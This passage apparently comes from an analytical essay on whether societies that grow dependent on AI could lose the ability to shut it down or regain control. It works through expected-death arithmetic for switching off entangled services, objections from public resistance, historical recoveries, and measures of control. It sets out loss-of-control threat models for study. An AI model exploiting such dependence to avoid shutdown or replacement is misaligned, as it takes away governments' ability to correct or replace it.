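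Each added service also means that stronger evidence of danger is needed to justify a shutdown. Stopping seven services is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 2.1 per cent, and stopping twenty only if it is above 6 per cent. The department that added the seventh service probably considered whether the AI would improve the department's work, and had no reason to consider how this would affect a national safety decision.

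The example leaves out two effects that would change the result in opposite directions. First, an AI that runs more services can do more damage. If each service after the first added 10 deaths to the expected harm, the decision would flip at the nineteenth service instead of the seventh, and if each added 15 or more, it would never flip. Second, services that all stop at once need the same engineers and spare staff. If every additional service added one death to the harm from stopping each of the others, the decision would flip at the sixth.

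The government also wrongly compares the one-time deaths from stopping with only one year of risk from continuing. If the chance of disaster stays at 2 per cent a year, it reaches about 18 per cent over ten years, or about 915 expected deaths. Stopping is then the better choice even with twenty services, where it would cause 300 deaths. The government could do better still by training staff for a year before stopping. If this cut the deaths from 15 per service to 5, the expected total would be about 200, half of them from leaving the model on for that year.

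Even if switching off AI today would do great harm, a government may still be able to do it later if it prepares. It becomes trapped if it keeps putting off that preparation, and it has political reasons to delay. Switching AI off would certainly cause deaths, and newspapers would blame the minister for them, but nobody could prove that doing so had prevented a disaster.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a government needs more than legal authority to shut down an AI. A simple shutdown works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The government in the example fails only the last condition, but a real one might fail all three. A backup can make a shutdown easier or harder. Paper cards make it easier to stop a dispatch AI, while a second copy of the same AI keeps the service running but gives officials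 one more system to find and stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the entangled AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But governments still change the grid's rules, owners and equipment while it runs, even though they have been unable to do without electricity for a century. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that people can keep meaningful control without approving every action, as long as they can change a system's objectives and limits, or replace it. The Pentagon gave up Claude by replacing it with another model, without handing the work back to people. Replacement fails if the new model has the same flaw, however, and a government that only suspects a flaw may be unable to check.

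### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual loss of influence leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. In a dispatch centre, for example, a bad outage might slow the loss by leading the city to hire more staff.

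He names several missing mechanisms. People act on what they believe about a technology, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank, so one widely reported death could turn a city against an AI with a good average record. People also organise, like the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, or the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. And people who feel that something is taking away their freedom tend to resist it, which psychologists call *reactance*. The European Union, the United States and China also regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to lose control at the same speed.

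Fear of advanced AI could change how AI develops before advanced AI exists. Jedlička calls this change a "social singularity". It differs from the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress itself transforms everything.

Some of the mechanisms he describes would make dependence worse. Early choices can bind later ones, as when an 1846 British law settled a dispute over railway track width. People whose jobs depend on AI may organise to defend it, and others may grow attached to AI companions. He also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that defeating a revolt can set a society's path permanently. He gives convincing reasons to doubt that the slide would be smooth and unopposed, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win.

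Kulveit and colleagues can answer that protest has worked partly because governments needed the protesters. If dispatchers strike today, ambulances stop, so the city has to negotiate. Once an AI can take every call, the same strike would achieve much less. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments prevent unrest. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will object while their work still gives them bargaining power. Public services give some reason to hope they will, because outages and mistakes are visible early and affect voters directly.

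Sienicki and Sienicki consider the related objection that institutions will adapt. Aviation and nuclear power became safer as regulators and engineers learned from accidents. But institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI takes on new work faster than they learn to supervise it.

### What past recoveries show

The length of a failure is weak evidence that it is permanent. Many South Korean systems were still down four weeks after the fire, but all of them eventually came back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that a loss of human control would be permanent has to explain what would keep preventing recovery.

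States have also rebuilt services after far worse damage. Western Germany had bombed cities and wrecked railways in 1945, but it still had engineers, railway workers and clerks who knew how to run them. Much of the repair depended on materials, money and time. This recovery is weak evidence that a city could restore human operation if its equipment were intact but its staff had never worked without AI.

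Cambodia is a harder test because the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, killed or drove out most of its educated population. By common estimates, about 50 of its roughly 500 doctors remained. The country trained new ones with help from Vietnam and others, but rebuilding its health service took decades. Skills can stay lost for much longer. After Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, people in Britain minted no coins for about two hundred years.

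Cambodia could recover partly because doctors elsewhere still knew medicine. If every country had handed the same work to AI, there might be no foreign teachers to invite. Even then, the loss probably wouldn't be permanent in dispatch or payroll. Instructions would survive in archives, and the people who first ran ambulances from paper cards worked out the method without teachers. A working AI could also help train the people who would replace it. Relearning would be possible, though it might take years and many people might die in the meantime.

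The reply from Kulveit and colleagues is stronger on motives than on skills. They point out that even the cruellest regimes in history relied on people and could collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. Cambodia had to train doctors because nothing else could treat its patients. A state whose AI already did the work would not face that pressure, so past recoveries are weak evidence of whether it would ever choose to rebuild its human workforce. The case for permanence therefore depends mainly on whether people would still have the power to demand a change, and much less on whether they could relearn the work.

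Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which civilisation never rebuilds is possible but extremely unlikely. This is relevant to whether a catastrophe could make the loss of human control permanent, but it doesn't settle whether civilisation could carry on with people permanently having no say in it.

### What would raise or lower confidence

The most informative event would be a government finding a serious fault in an AI that several services can't do without. If the government left the AI on for a year while training staff, it would be dependent but planning to end that dependence. If it still had no alternative ten years later, and fewer trained staff than when it found the fault, the case that the loss of control is permanent would be considerably stronger. A successful return to human operation after many years of AI use would weaken that case, especially if few of the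 staff had ever done the work without AI.

Governments could use drills to estimate each year how much harm stopping would cause, without waiting for such an event. In the switch-off example, a state that went from seven services to nine but cut deaths per service from 15 to 10 would have reduced the total from 105 to 90, making stopping a viable option again. It would be a bad sign if the total rose every year despite repeated warnings.

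A council could also test whether it still controls an AI-run service by ordering a change that the vendor advises against, such as a new sequence of payments, and recording how long the change takes. If such orders regularly took effect within weeks, the council would still be in charge even with few clerks, but if technical objections kept blocking them, its authority would be largely formal.

To test the wider argument, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without human supervision. Rising figures would show that institutions need people less, but not that institutions had stopped responding to people. To find that out, researchers would have to compare places that adopted AI at different speeds and see whether strikes,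 complaints and elections changed policy less often where AI did more of the work. If they found no difference after AI had replaced a large part of the workforce, that would count heavily against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often services recover afterwards. The recovery rate can mislead because better protection can lower it. Suppose a country would have ten large failures in a century and would never fully regain control after one of them. If new backups prevent six of the other nine, the recovery rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent, even though the country has six fewer failures and is no more likely to lose control permanently.
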